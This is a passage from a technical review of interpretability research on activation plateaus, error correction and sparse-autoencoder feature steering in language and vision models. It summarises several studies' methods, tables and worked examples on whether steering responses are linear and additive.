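Heimersheim and Mendel looked for plateaus because of a theory about superposition. Interference between overlapping features is tolerable when a model only stores them. But if the model also computes with them, each step adds more interference, and after several layers the noise could exceed the signal. Theoretical work on such computation suggests that the network needs error correction, which here means suppressing small readings and passing on large ones.

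Suppose a model has 20,000 features in 768 dimensions, the size of GPT-2 small's residual stream, and changes of less than 2 in a feature have no effect on later layers. A random direction of length one typically has a dot product of about 0.036 with a given feature direction. Adding 10 units of it changes a typical feature by about 0.36 and the most affected of the 20,000 by about 1.5, so the addition has no effect on later layers. Adding 10 units of one feature's own direction changes that feature by 10, well over the threshold.

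The theory therefore predicts plateaus around real activations, because small random pushes look like interference. It also predicts that pushes along a true feature direction will leave the plateau sooner than pushes of the same size along other directions, because they concentrate the change in one feature. This second prediction could be used to test whether SAE features are the units that the model computes with.

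### Sensitive directions

Researchers call a direction sensitive if a small push along it changes the output a lot. Heimersheim and Mendel had no established feature directions to test, so they pushed each activation towards the activation from an unrelated passage. According to the theory, the difference between two real activations involves only a few hundred features. Small pushes barely changed the output, but this plateau ended at a shorter distance for pushes towards real activations than for pushes towards artificial ones.

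Lee and Heimersheim found a flaw in this comparison. Moving from the original activation towards any target also subtracts the original, and that subtraction has a large effect of its own. They therefore built new directions from the difference between two other activations. Over about 2 million tokens, directions built from real activations had only slightly more effect than those built from artificial ones. Heimersheim has since added a note to the 2024 report expressing less confidence in its result on sensitive directions.

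With the better baseline, Lee and Heimersheim tested SAE features that were inactive in the passage. In every SAE they tried, adding a feature's direction changed the output more than adding a direction drawn uniformly at random. Feature directions had larger effects than differences between artificial activations in some SAEs and smaller effects in others. Features from SAEs that use fewer features per token had larger effects. One mundane explanation Lee and Heimersheim suggest is that these features may point more along the directions in which activations vary most.

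These results are averages over tokens, and Lee and Heimersheim acknowledge that averaging may hide the shapes of individual curves. The average can rise gradually even when each curve is a step, as with an SAE's thresholds.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* tested whether a sum of SAE features behaves like a real activation. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations in two ways. The simple method replaced each active feature with another that is active about equally often. The careful method also reproduced how similar each feature's direction was to that of the strongest feature. They then pushed real activations at layer 1 towards different targets and recorded how far they had pushed when the final layer changed fastest. The average distance was 20.6 units towards other real activations, 21.7 towards the careful imitations,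 24.8 towards the simple ones and 26.2 towards random points with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Part of the gap between the careful and simple imitations arose because the simple ones were further away.

When Giglemiani and colleagues perturbed the imitation activations in random directions, the output began to change sooner than it did around real activations. Reconstruction error explained very little of this difference. So an activation can consist entirely of SAE features, at realistic strengths, and still lack the full plateau of a real one. Steering is a milder change because it adds one feature to a real activation instead of replacing the whole activation, but we can't assume that the steered activation has as wide a plateau as the original.

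### Removing a feature and doubling it

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of April 2024, Jack Lindsey trained an SAE on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. On inputs where a feature was active, Lindsey either set its activation to zero or doubled it, two changes of equal size, and measured the average increase in the model's prediction loss. According to Giglemiani and colleagues, removing the feature had a significantly larger effect than doubling it.

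The two edits move the residual stream by the same distance in opposite directions. If the loss changed in proportion to the edit, removing a useful feature would raise it by as much as doubling the feature would lower it. Suppose that amount is 0.02, and that disturbing the model in either direction also raises the loss by 0.03. Removal then raises the loss by 0.05 and doubling raises it by 0.01. The extra increase can arise even when every token's score responds linearly, because the loss is a curved function of the scores. Lindsey's result therefore shows that adding and subtracting a feature don't have equal and opposite effects on performance, but it doesn't show that the nonlinearity is inside the model.

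A second, more suggestive finding, from Giglemiani and colleagues, is that weakening a feature changed the output distribution almost as much as removing it did. A proportional response would produce this result only if the weakening were nearly complete. But the experiment had only one layer between the SAE and the output, so it provides little evidence about how effects build up over depth.

Lee and Heimersheim connect the asymmetry to their own finding that subtracting the original activation has a large effect. In both cases, the edit removes something the model was using. The effects of removing features are therefore poor predictors of the effects of adding them.

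### Testing whether feature directions are privileged

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether a push along one candidate feature direction breaks the plateau sooner than a push divided between two such directions. This comparison doesn't depend on how sensitive the model is to a given direction overall.

Most of their experiments used Gemma-2-9B. They took 30 five-token prompts and rotated the residual stream at the last token, at layer 2, towards a chosen direction. Keeping the length fixed, they replaced the activation $\mathbf{x}$ with

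$$\mathbf{x}(\theta)=\cos\theta\;\mathbf{x}+\sin\theta\;\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert\,\mathbf{u},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle of rotation and $\mathbf{u}$ is the part of the direction perpendicular to $\mathbf{x}$, scaled to length one. They then measured the distance between the original and perturbed activations at the second-to-last layer and took the median over the prompts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which this distance passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the maximum response of the less responsive one, so that both were certain to reach it.

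After measuring both directions separately, they rotated towards mixtures of the two. A mixing angle $\varphi$ of 0 degrees means only the first direction, 90 degrees only the second, and 45 degrees an even mixture. They fitted the plateau-breaking angles with the curve

$$\left(\frac{\sin\theta\cos\varphi}{\sin\theta_1}\right)^{p}+\left(\frac{\sin\theta\sin\varphi}{\sin\theta_2}\right)^{p}=1,$$

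where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the angles for the two pure directions. The exponent $p$ is the quantity of interest.

If $p$ is 2, the curve is an ellipse. After adjusting for how sensitive each direction is, a mixture breaks the plateau at the same size of push as either pure direction, so the model responds to the pure directions no differently than to their mixtures. If $p$ is above 2, the curve bulges outwards, and a mixture needs a larger push than a pure direction. If $p$ is infinite, each direction has an independent threshold. An even mixture then has to be 41% larger than a pure push, because its component along each direction is only about 71% of its length.

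The table gives the mean exponents with 95% confidence intervals. The last column converts each mean into the extra push that an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions would need, measured by the sine of the angle.

| Type of direction | Mean $p$ | 95% interval | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 6.2% |
| SAE features | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 4.3% |
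| Optimised for large effect | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 3.3% |
| Average difference between random prompts | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 0.8% |
| Directions of greatest variation | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 0.5% |

A contrastive direction is the difference between the average activations on two matched sets of prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The directions in the fourth row are the most demanding control, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built them in the same way but without a shared concept. Their exponent is close to 2, so averaging differences between activations isn't enough to produce the effect.

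The candidate features differ clearly from the controls, but the effect is small. An even mixture of two SAE directions needs a perturbation only about 4% larger than either direction alone. There is also less evidence for SAE features than for contrastive directions. The SAE result comes from the 33 most active features of a single SAE with about 16,000 features, at layer 2 of one model. For contrastive directions, the mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across six models and a range of layers, thresholds and measures of the response, and when the researchers added the direction instead of rotating towards it.

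The exponent describes how the response depends on direction, not strength. The underlying model applies an unspecified function to a sum of powers, so the response can increase with strength along a straight line, a step or any other rising curve. An exponent of 2.28 therefore does not mean that the response grows as the 2.28th power of strength.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that superposition with error correction requires $p>2$. When $p=2$, a square matrix with one row per dimension fully describes the model's sensitivity. With such a matrix, no more directions can stand out than there are dimensions, but superposition involves more features than dimensions. An exponent above 2 removes this limit.

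The researchers checked the method on a toy network that cleans up noisy inputs, using 1,024 neurons to handle 4 to 16 times as many features. For the true features, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4. It fell towards 2 as they rotated the directions away from the true ones, and was 2.3 to 2.6 at a cosine of about 0.8 with the true directions. In Gemma, the exponent for contrastive directions fell from about 2.4 to 2.0 as they rotated the directions towards random ones. They conclude that the exponents measured in language models are probably lower bounds, since SAE and contrastive directions only approximate the true features.

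The toy network supports the method more than the theory. Its weights are random apart from a few tuned settings, and its neurons cube their output, which suppresses small inputs by design. It shows that the exponent detects error correction when it is present, but not whether language models have it.

The paper also suggests that plateaus could come from a general robustness that models learn in training, unrelated to interference between features. Or real activations could lie on a curved surface, with later layers moving activations that are slightly off it back onto it. In that case, the mechanism need not involve fixed feature directions. Under either account, candidate features and controls would still differ, but for a different reason. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also searched for the directions with the highest exponents and tentatively concluded that some of them do not otherwise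 behave like features. A high exponent seems to be necessary but not sufficient for a feature direction.

### Sensitivity is not the same as an advantage over mixtures

Preliminary experiments on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B appear less favorable to SAE features. They compared contrastive, SAE feature and random directions at an early layer and measured the distance at the second-to-last layer. Contrastive directions, such as English to Mandarin, broke the plateau after small rotations. SAE feature directions needed much larger rotations and in most cases behaved like random directions, whether the features were active on the prompt, active on the opposite kind of prompt, or picked at random.

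The two results are compatible because the exponent test divides out each direction's own sensitivity. Suppose two SAE directions and a typical random direction each break the plateau at 40 degrees, so the SAE directions are no more sensitive than random ones. If an even mixture of the two SAE directions breaks it at 42 degrees, their exponent is still about 2.3. Two contrastive directions could each break it at 15 degrees and their mixture at 16. They would be much more sensitive than the SAE directions but have a similar relative advantage over their mixture. A pair of very sensitive directions could also have an exponent of exactly 2.

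Sensitivity is the more practical quantity for steering, since it determines how much of a direction must be added before it has an effect. The low sensitivity of SAE directions is also evidence against the simplest version of the theory, in which they are the model's own features. If that were true, adding one of them should concentrate the change as much as possible and end the plateau early. Contrastive directions, which may combine many SAE features, ended it much sooner than SAE directions did. This suggests that contrastive directions are closer to what later layers respond to, at least at these early layers and for these concepts.

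### Steering as a move between basins

If activations sit on plateaus, steering may work by moving them from one plateau to another. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, using models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They moved activations around a circle of fixed length and measured how much the output of a group of layers changed per degree. Real activations were in basins, where the output changed slowly, and a barrier of fast change usually separated two of them. Artificial activations with matching statistics tended to share one basin.

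They found the same structure along steering directions. In Llama, the direction from the average English activation to the average Chinese one passed through two basins. The model's most likely next token was English in the first basin and Chinese in the second. For this test, they removed the preceding text so that the MLPs would do most of the computation.

If basins matter, the best strength should differ from token to token, because each activation starts at a different distance from the next basin. Finlayson and colleagues therefore chose the strength separately for each token, so that the activation landed at the point of slowest change in the neighbouring basin. The table shows how often the model's most likely next token was Chinese or clearly not Chinese; the rest, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language.

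| Choice of strength | Chinese, Wikipedia | Not Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, web text | Not Chinese, web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Fixed, tuned on Wikipedia | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Chosen per token from the basins | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |

The basin method did best throughout and needed no tuning, but it beat a tuned fixed strength by only about one percentage point on Wikipedia and up to three on other web text. The paper's introduction reports a 19% reduction in non-Chinese tokens, which is the relative change on web text, from 8.2% to 6.6%. The improvement supports the idea that overshooting or undershooting a basin makes steering fail, but one well-chosen strength gives most of the benefit. These were contrastive directions between languages, and basins along SAE feature directions could look different.

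### Following an injected feature with later SAEs

The plateau experiments measured the size of the overall change, in either the late activations or the output probabilities, but not the target feature's own activation. A late-layer distance of 5 could mean that the target feature rose by 5 and nothing else moved, or that it rose by 3 while unrelated components changed by 4. The target could rise in proportion to the strength throughout a plateau and past its edge, with the jump coming entirely from other features. Measuring the target's response requires an SAE at the later layer and a range of strengths.

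There are very few studies of this kind. The closest, *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026), added SAE feature directions at one layer and read an SAE at a later one. It tested 300 features in each of four models, with one to four layers between the two SAEs. To measure off-target effects, it counted how many of a fixed set of commonly active later features changed by more than 0.05. It did not plot a response curve for the later feature corresponding to the one added, and nearly all its results come from a single strength, one times the feature direction.

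Duan predicted these side effects from feature properties that can be measured without intervening on the model. In GPT-2 small, features whose directions had many close neighbours changed more of the later features, with a rank correlation of 0.47. In Pythia-70M and Llama-3.1-8B, the best single predictor was how strongly the feature's direction directly affects the output tokens. Duan motivated the predictors with a linear approximation, in which each later feature changes by the intervention strength times a slope, but did not test whether the changes are proportional to strength. In a small GPT-2 trial, features predicted to have few side effects caused fewer per unit of overall effect at strengths of 0.5 and 1, but this advantage weakened at 2.

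Duan's results show how much the response depends on the input. For each feature, Duan compared the change in the output scores on each passage with the average change over all passages. If later layers acted as one fixed linear map, the cosine between the two would be 1. For the feature groups selected in the main test, the average absolute cosine was 0.80 to 0.88 in Pythia-70M and 0.54 to 0.61 in GPT-2 small, but only about 0.17 to 0.22 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the two larger models, adding the same direction to different passages changed the output in very different directions. The response on any one passage could still be linear in the strength of the added direction, but a slope measured on one passage would poorly predict the response on another.

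To study how a language model detects a concept added to its activations, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tracks later features across a range of injection strengths, although the researchers injected concept vectors, not SAE feature directions. Some features in the layers just after the injection became steadily more active as the strength increased in the positive direction. Others, mostly in later layers, rose and then fell as the strength went from strongly negative to strongly positive. The researchers attribute this to the first group suppressing the second. A later feature's response can therefore change direction because of other features, even when those features respond monotonically.

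## Whether gradients and single-feature effects predict larger interventions

People who steer a model would like to predict how its output will change without trying every edit. One shortcut is to calculate how fast the output changes at zero strength and multiply that slope by the size of the planned edit. Another is to measure the effects of several features separately and add them up. Both would be exact if the output were a linear function of the activation, so their errors indicate how nonlinear the response is at the strengths people use.

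### Predicting an edit from the slope at zero

Let $F(\mathbf{x})$ be a number computed from the model's output, such as the log-probability of the correct answer. If an edit changes the activation from $\mathbf{x}$ to $\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\Delta}$, its first-order effect is

$$\boldsymbol{\Delta}\cdot\nabla F(\mathbf{x}),$$

where the gradient $\nabla F(\mathbf{x})$ lists how fast $F$ changes with each coordinate of the activation. For steering, the edit is $\alpha\,\mathbf{d}$ and the first-order effect is $\alpha\,(\mathbf{d}\cdot\nabla F(\mathbf{x}))$, a straight line that touches the true response curve at zero strength. This slope is the output's counterpart of the Jacobian between features. One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust a model's weights, gives the gradient, and a dot product then predicts the effect of any feature.

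In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested these predictions on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE per model. Their eleven tasks included naming capitals, finding antonyms and subtracting two-digit numbers. They measured the log-probability of the correct answer in units of its standard deviation within each task.

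The first test used very small steps at the last token of the prompt, each a quarter of the activation's usual standard deviation along the feature direction. The slope had the correct sign for all 380 combinations of feature and task, and the median ratio of measured to predicted effect was between 1.000 and 1.001 in each model. But these steps typically changed the answer's probability by only 0.02% to 0.09% of its value, so a probability of 0.5 would typically change by less than 0.0005. With steps this small, a near-perfect match mainly confirms that the gradients are correct.

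The slope's predictions failed more often at larger steps. Guo and colleagues added multiples of each feature's maximum activation on their test prompts and counted a prediction as failed when the measured response differed from it by more than 50%. When they added the maximum itself, the prediction failed for 4–24% of features chosen by a statistical importance score and 7–15% of features chosen by regression, depending on the model. At five times the maximum, it failed for 65–74% and 39–60%, respectively. The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration used ten times the maximum, although on a different model and at every token.

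These failure rates probably understate the error for ordinary steering, which only goes in one direction. Guo and colleagues calculated each response as half the difference between adding and subtracting the same amount, which cancels some of the curvature. Suppose the true response is $\alpha+0.5\,\alpha^2$. Adding one unit changes the output by 1.5, and subtracting one changes it by −0.5. Half the difference is 1, which matches the slope at zero, although the effect of adding is 50% larger than the slope predicts. Guo and colleagues also averaged over prompts, so errors in opposite directions could cancel.

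A rough prediction might still be good enough for choosing which feature to steer with. Guo and colleagues checked whether the feature with the steepest slope also had the largest measured response in 28 combinations of model and task. The table gives the number of combinations in which it did at each step size, where SD is a standard deviation of ordinary variation and "max" is the feature's maximum activation. Choosing a feature at random would succeed in about 3.3 of the 28.

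| Step size | 1 SD | 2 SD | 5 SD | 10 SD | 1 max | 2 max | 5 max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest response per unit added | 28 | 27 | 19 | 17 | 16 | 10 | 5 |
| Largest total response | 28 | 26 | 20 | 17 | 18 | 12 | 10 |

When the step is five times each feature's maximum, the slope predicts which feature has the largest response per unit little better than chance. It predicts which has the largest total response somewhat better, partly because features with higher maxima get larger steps.

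### A correct sign is weaker than a correct size

Guo and colleagues also removed features one at a time from every token except the first, on each prompt separately. The table compares the slope's predictions with those of a linear probe. The probe is a straight line, fitted across ordinary prompts, that relates the answer's log-probability to the activation's component along the feature direction. The sign rates leave out removals that had no effect.

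| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sign, slope | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Correct sign, probe | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
| Mean absolute error, slope | 0.026 | 0.097 | 0.082 | 0.009 |
| Mean absolute error, probe | 0.329 | 0.216 | 0.196 | 0.308 |
| Correlation with true effect, slope | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.97 |

The probe's sign rates are below the 50% expected by chance because the probe reads only the last token. If the feature is inactive there, the probe predicts no change, which Guo and colleagues counted as a wrong sign. Comparing errors is fairer to the probe, but the slope still did better on every model.

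A prediction of 0.1 for an effect of 1 has the correct sign, so a high rate of correct signs doesn't show that the predicted sizes are accurate. On the two Gemma models, the slope's sign was correct more than 90% of the time, but its correlation with the true effect was only about 0.6, which means a straight-line fit accounts for about 36% of the variation. On GPT-2 and Llama, the predicted sizes were also close to the true ones. Although removing a feature is a fairly mild edit that never moves the feature outside its usual range, the slope did not reliably predict the size of the effect on Gemma.

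The probe's failure has a more general cause than the choice of token it reads. Suppose two coordinates of the activation are always equal on ordinary text, and the output equals the second. A line fitted to predict the output from the first coordinate would have a slope of 1, but changing that coordinate alone would have no effect. Guo and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the model, no statistic computed from ordinary activations and outputs can determine the first-order effect of an edit outside the directions in which those activations vary. In their small groups of comparable prompts, more than 99.9% of a typical steering edit's length lay outside those directions.

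In the small-step test, the probe's coefficient was typically about 130 to 400 times the measured steering effect. Even a perfectly straight plot of a feature's activation against the model's behaviour on ordinary text therefore does not show how that behaviour changes when the feature's direction is added.

### Adding up the effects of several features

One of Guo and colleagues' examples shows how errors can grow when an edit involves more features. Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing one feature raised this to 0.403, a standardised effect of 0.201. The prediction from the slope was 0.224, which is 11% too high. Removing ten features together had an effect of 0.381, and the prediction from the sum of their slopes was 0.479, which is 26% too high. They chose this example after seeing their overall results, so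 it is only an illustration.

Such a sum can be wrong because the response to each feature is nonlinear, or because the features interact, so that removing one changes the effect of removing another. When Guo and colleagues scaled down edits that removed whole sets of features, the error shrank roughly with the square of the edit size, as expected for a smooth response. At full size, interactions accounted for more than half of the error only on Gemma-2-9B.

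Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured interactions directly. At one token of a prompt, they took the 16 most active features, kept a random subset $S$ of them and removed the others:

$$\mathbf{x}(S)=\mathbf{x}-\sum_{i\notin S} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

Everything else in the activation, including the SAE's reconstruction error, stayed the same. They then recorded a behaviour $g(S)$, such as how much higher the model scores the correct verb form than the wrong one. For each prompt they ran 384 subsets, used 256 of them to fit an additive model

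$$a(S)=\theta_0+\sum_{i\in S}\theta_i ,$$

and tested it on the other 128. The additivity residual is the model's mean squared error divided by the variance of $g$. It is 0 if the features' effects add up exactly, and 0.05 means that the additive model misses 5% of the variance.

The $\theta_i$ are fitted to all the combinations at once, so they need not equal the effects measured one feature at a time. This makes the test easier to pass than one that adds up separate measurements. Suppose the behaviour is 0 with neither of two features, 1 with either one and 3 with both. The separate effects add up to 2, a third less than the joint effect. The best-fitting additive model gives each feature an effect of 1.5 and predicts −0.25, 1.25, 1.25 and 2.75, with a residual of only 0.05.

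Ma and colleagues tested six behaviours, including copying a name and choosing a pronoun, on Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. At the main layer they used in each model, the median residual was between 0.015 and 0.08. It was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, while a control with a truly linear output gave zero to within rounding error. Features already active on a prompt therefore combine almost additively, meaning that a fitted sum describes their joint effects well. As the example above shows, adding up effects measured one at a time can still produce sizeable errors when the residual is this small.

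Adding a term for every pair of features corrected much of the sum's error. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual behaviour on the held-out subsets rose from 0.978 to 0.996. Sixteen features form 120 pairs, so the model with pair terms needs many more measurements.

The residual also depended on the distance to the output. Its median was 0.11 to 0.32 at the earliest layers tested and usually much lower at late layers, which fits the evidence that small nonlinearities compound over depth. Smaller edits were more additive. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each feature's contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine settings.

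They also tested whether SAE features are special in this respect by rotating the 16 contributions into 16 new ones that span the same space and have the same total, then keeping or removing those instead. SAE features had the lower median residual in all 18 comparisons, but the gap ranged from large (0.022 against 0.120 for verb agreement in Mistral) to negligible (0.0646 against 0.0656 for comparing numbers in the same model).

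One possible reason is that later layers process SAE features more separately than arbitrary mixtures of them. But part of the advantage may come from keeping every feature within its usual range. Removing a rotated contribution can push some of the original features below zero or above their starting activation, which removing an SAE feature never does.

### Adding several steering directions

Those edits all remove something the model was already using, whereas steering adds directions. In Ma and colleagues' one test of steering, an additive model fit much less well. They took 16 SAE features that earlier work had selected for steering Llama-3.1 8B, each at a different layer, and added random combinations of their directions at fixed strengths. They then measured Llama's accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions. The additive model left 64% of the variance in accuracy unexplained, and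 its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the actual accuracy. Including terms for pairs of features lowered the unexplained share to 39% and raised the correlation to 0.78.

The results varied widely by subject. The additive model left 22% of the variance unexplained in engineering and 92% in chemistry, and in law, adding the pair terms made the predictions worse. Interaction generally increased with the number of directions. In a smaller run, the unexplained share rose from 26% with six directions to 79% with twenty, though not at every step.

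We can't attribute the whole difference to adding instead of removing. The directions were added at many layers, so the model processed each one before the next was added. Accuracy is also a coarser measure than a score, because it changes only when a different answer scores highest.

### The same feature on different prompts

A slope also has to hold on more than one prompt to be useful. Guo and colleagues replaced each prompt's own gradient with the average gradient over other prompts with the same task, answer and length. The mean error for removals roughly doubled on GPT-2, almost quadrupled on Llama, and rose by 10–20% on the Gemma models. Even closely matched prompts can therefore have quite different slopes.

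Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, examined this for the whole output instead of a single answer. They removed the same active feature in up to 64 contexts and compared the resulting changes in the model's scores for all tokens to see whether the feature's effect had a consistent direction. They used three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 features, after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

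They expected a feature's role to influence whether its effects changed with context. A feature involved in recalling that Paris is in France might affect the same words in every context, while one involved in copying a word from earlier in the prompt should promote "apple" in one context and "car" in another. They therefore selected features from a task about cities and countries and from four tasks that involve copying, labelling, rule-following or translation. The table counts features with a consistent direction and those whose effects varied within a small number of dimensions.

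| Features tested | Number | One consistent direction | A few dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and similar tasks, all SAEs | 239 | 3 | 3 |
| Cities and countries, ReLU SAE | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 |
| Cities and countries, TopK SAE | 1,167 | 14 | 424 |
| Cities and countries, Matryoshka SAE | 1,750 | 6 | 530 |

The first row counts a feature once for each task it was selected for. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. The last column is 14%, 36% and 30% for the three city-and-country groups.

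Consistent directions were very rare even among the factual features. Removing a feature always changes the model's activation along the same line, by an amount equal to the feature's own activation, so any difference in direction comes from the layers after the edit.

The features were still important. In one labelling task, removing nine selected features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. A feature can have a large effect on a task even if its effect on the output varies.

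Duan's comparison of output changes on different passages supported the same conclusion. In both cases, the response on each prompt could still be linear. Hoang and colleagues only removed features completely, so they did not test how the effect grows with the strength of the intervention.

Whether a feature's effect looks consistent also depends on which output is measured. A copying feature could raise the correct answer's score by the same amount on every prompt while changing the scores of different other words. Its effect would look consistent on Guo and colleagues' measure, which tracks the correct answer, but inconsistent on Hoang and colleagues' measure, which compares the scores of all words.

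Hoang and colleagues' categories depend on cut-offs they chose, and most of the features they tested fitted none of their patterns clearly. They also started from the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, so they measured effects in a slightly degraded model. Their counts could differ for other models and layers, but a response curve averaged over prompts still needs a measure of the spread between prompts.

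### What counts as the same strength

Comparing two response curves requires a common scale for intervention strength. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, tested how much the choice of scale matters. They used pairs of five-word sentence openings, with one opening in each pair that should continue with "is" and one that should continue with "are". For a fixed group of 12 SAE features in Llama-3.1-8B, they multiplied each feature's difference in activation between the two openings by that feature's direction, then added the results to the model's internal activations for one opening. This pushed the model towards the other opening's verb.

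Zhang and colleagues also recalculated the feature activations by finding the non-negative values that best reconstruct the original vector, using only features the SAE's encoder had turned on. The resulting edit combines the same feature directions in different proportions and has a different total length. They rescaled it to the same strength as the encoder's edit and compared the two edits' effects on the score difference between "is" and "are".

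The experiment used two definitions of "the same strength". Under length matching, the two edits had the same total length across all edited tokens. Under output matching, they produced the same KL divergence between the original and edited next-token probabilities. On 304 new inputs, the average gap between the two edits' effects was 0.181 logits (the model's scores before softmax) under length matching and 0.021 under output matching. The difference of 0.160 had a 95% confidence interval of 0.131 to 0.191. The gap was also smaller under output matching on five earlier sets of inputs from three models.

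A gap of 0.181 is small compared with the encoder edit's typical effect, about 3.3 logits in an earlier set of similar inputs, but it can change which verb is more probable when the two are close. The encoder's edit made the other verb more probable on 175 of the 304 inputs. The length-matched edit did not do this on 11 of those 175, but did on one other input. The output-matched edit had the same outcome as the encoder's on all 304.

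Output matching has a built-in advantage, however, because it adjusts each edit using the model's output on the input being tested, and that output includes "is" and "are". Leaving those two words out of the calculation raised the average gap only slightly, to 0.029. But in a similar test on "himself" and "herself" in Gemma-2-2B, leaving out the answer words gave a gap of 0.139, larger than the 0.089 with no rescaling. The encoder's edit is also only a reference point, and agreeing with it does not make another edit more faithful to how the model works.

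Two edits that change the output by the same amount can also differ in their effect on the behaviour of interest. Zhang and colleagues scaled down an edit to a group of verb-agreement features in Gemma-2-9B until it changed the output as much as an edit to six randomly chosen features. On the 25 inputs where this worked, editing the agreement features moved the verb scores by 0.730 logits on average, while editing the random features moved them by 0.098. The edit to the random features mostly changed other parts of the output.

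The scale also affects the shape of a response curve. Suppose adding $\alpha$ units of direction A raises a score by $0.1\,\alpha$ and changes the output by a KL divergence of $0.001\,\alpha^2$. For direction B, the figures are $0.2\,\alpha$ and $0.004\,\alpha^2$.

| Comparison | Units of A | Effect of A | Units of B | Effect of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal length | 10 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Equal KL divergence of 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

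Both responses are straight lines when plotted against length, and B's is twice as steep. They follow the same curve when plotted against KL divergence, with the effect doubling each time the KL divergence quadruples.

A test of linearity needs to plot the response against the amount of the feature direction added, in a unit that the researcher fixes before looking at the output. Output matching is better for comparing how much two directions affect a behaviour for the same overall disturbance. Multiples of the maximum activation are a valid unit for one feature, but the same multiple can mean very different lengths for two features. Averaging the curves of many features at the same multiple then mixes small additions with large ones.

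When an edit covers several tokens, its total length doesn't show how that length is divided between them. On 24 of the "himself" and "herself" inputs, the recalculated edits pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the encoder's but divided their length differently. Matching the length at each token separately gave an average gap of 0.012 logits, compared with 0.047 for matching the output and 0.085 for matching the total length. The sample is small, but these results suggest reporting the strength at each token as well as the total.

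## Measuring the feature again in generated images and text

The tests so far measure the edit's effects inside the model or on its next-token scores. Round-trip tests generate a complete image or text with the edit on, then switch the edit off and measure the feature again in that output.

The most detailed test of this kind is in *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026). Its method, RecSAEI, edits SAE features in vision transformers, decodes the edited activations into images and runs those images through the model again.

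### Editing a patch and decoding the image

A vision transformer cuts an image into small squares called patches and processes each one as a token. One extra token gathers information about the whole image. In DINOv3, the main model in the study, an image becomes 256 patch vectors of 1,024 numbers each. Gu and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE with 16,384 features on these vectors as they enter the last layer.

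To edit a patch feature, Gu and colleagues multiplied its activation by a factor $\gamma$ of 0, 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. They kept the SAE's reconstruction error, so each edited patch vector changed by $(\gamma-1)f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$. They edited only the patches where the feature was strongest, using the smallest set that held 80% of its total activation, with a minimum of four patches. They then passed the vectors through the last layer, and a separate decoder network turned them into an image. They ran this image through the original model and measured the feature again with the same SAE.

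They compared each result with an image decoded from unedited activations, because decoding alone changes the picture. For example, if a feature reads 10 on the original photograph, 8 on the unedited reconstruction and 11 after the edit, the response is 3, not 1. This comparison removes errors that the decoder makes with or without the edit, but not errors that the edit causes.

### Direction, monotonicity and rank correlation

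Gu and colleagues report three measures of how well the new readings followed the edits:

- Direction correctness is the share of edits that moved the reading the intended way, up for a strengthened feature and down for a weakened one.
- Monotonicity is the share of response curves in which more strength kept raising the reading. Each curve covers one feature on one image.
- Strength correlation is the Spearman rank correlation between strength and response, averaged over the curves. It puts the strengths and the responses in order and correlates their positions in the two orders.

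| What the edit targets | Direction correct | Monotonic curves | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch features, using their own directions | 64.4% | 63.1% | 0.71 |
| Whole-image features, using combined patch directions | 87.0% | 73.9% | 0.93 |

The first row is the closest test of this report's question, and the result is weak. Edits to patch features moved readings in the right direction 64.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they moved readings up or down at random. More than a third of the curves were not monotonic, so they cannot be proportional.

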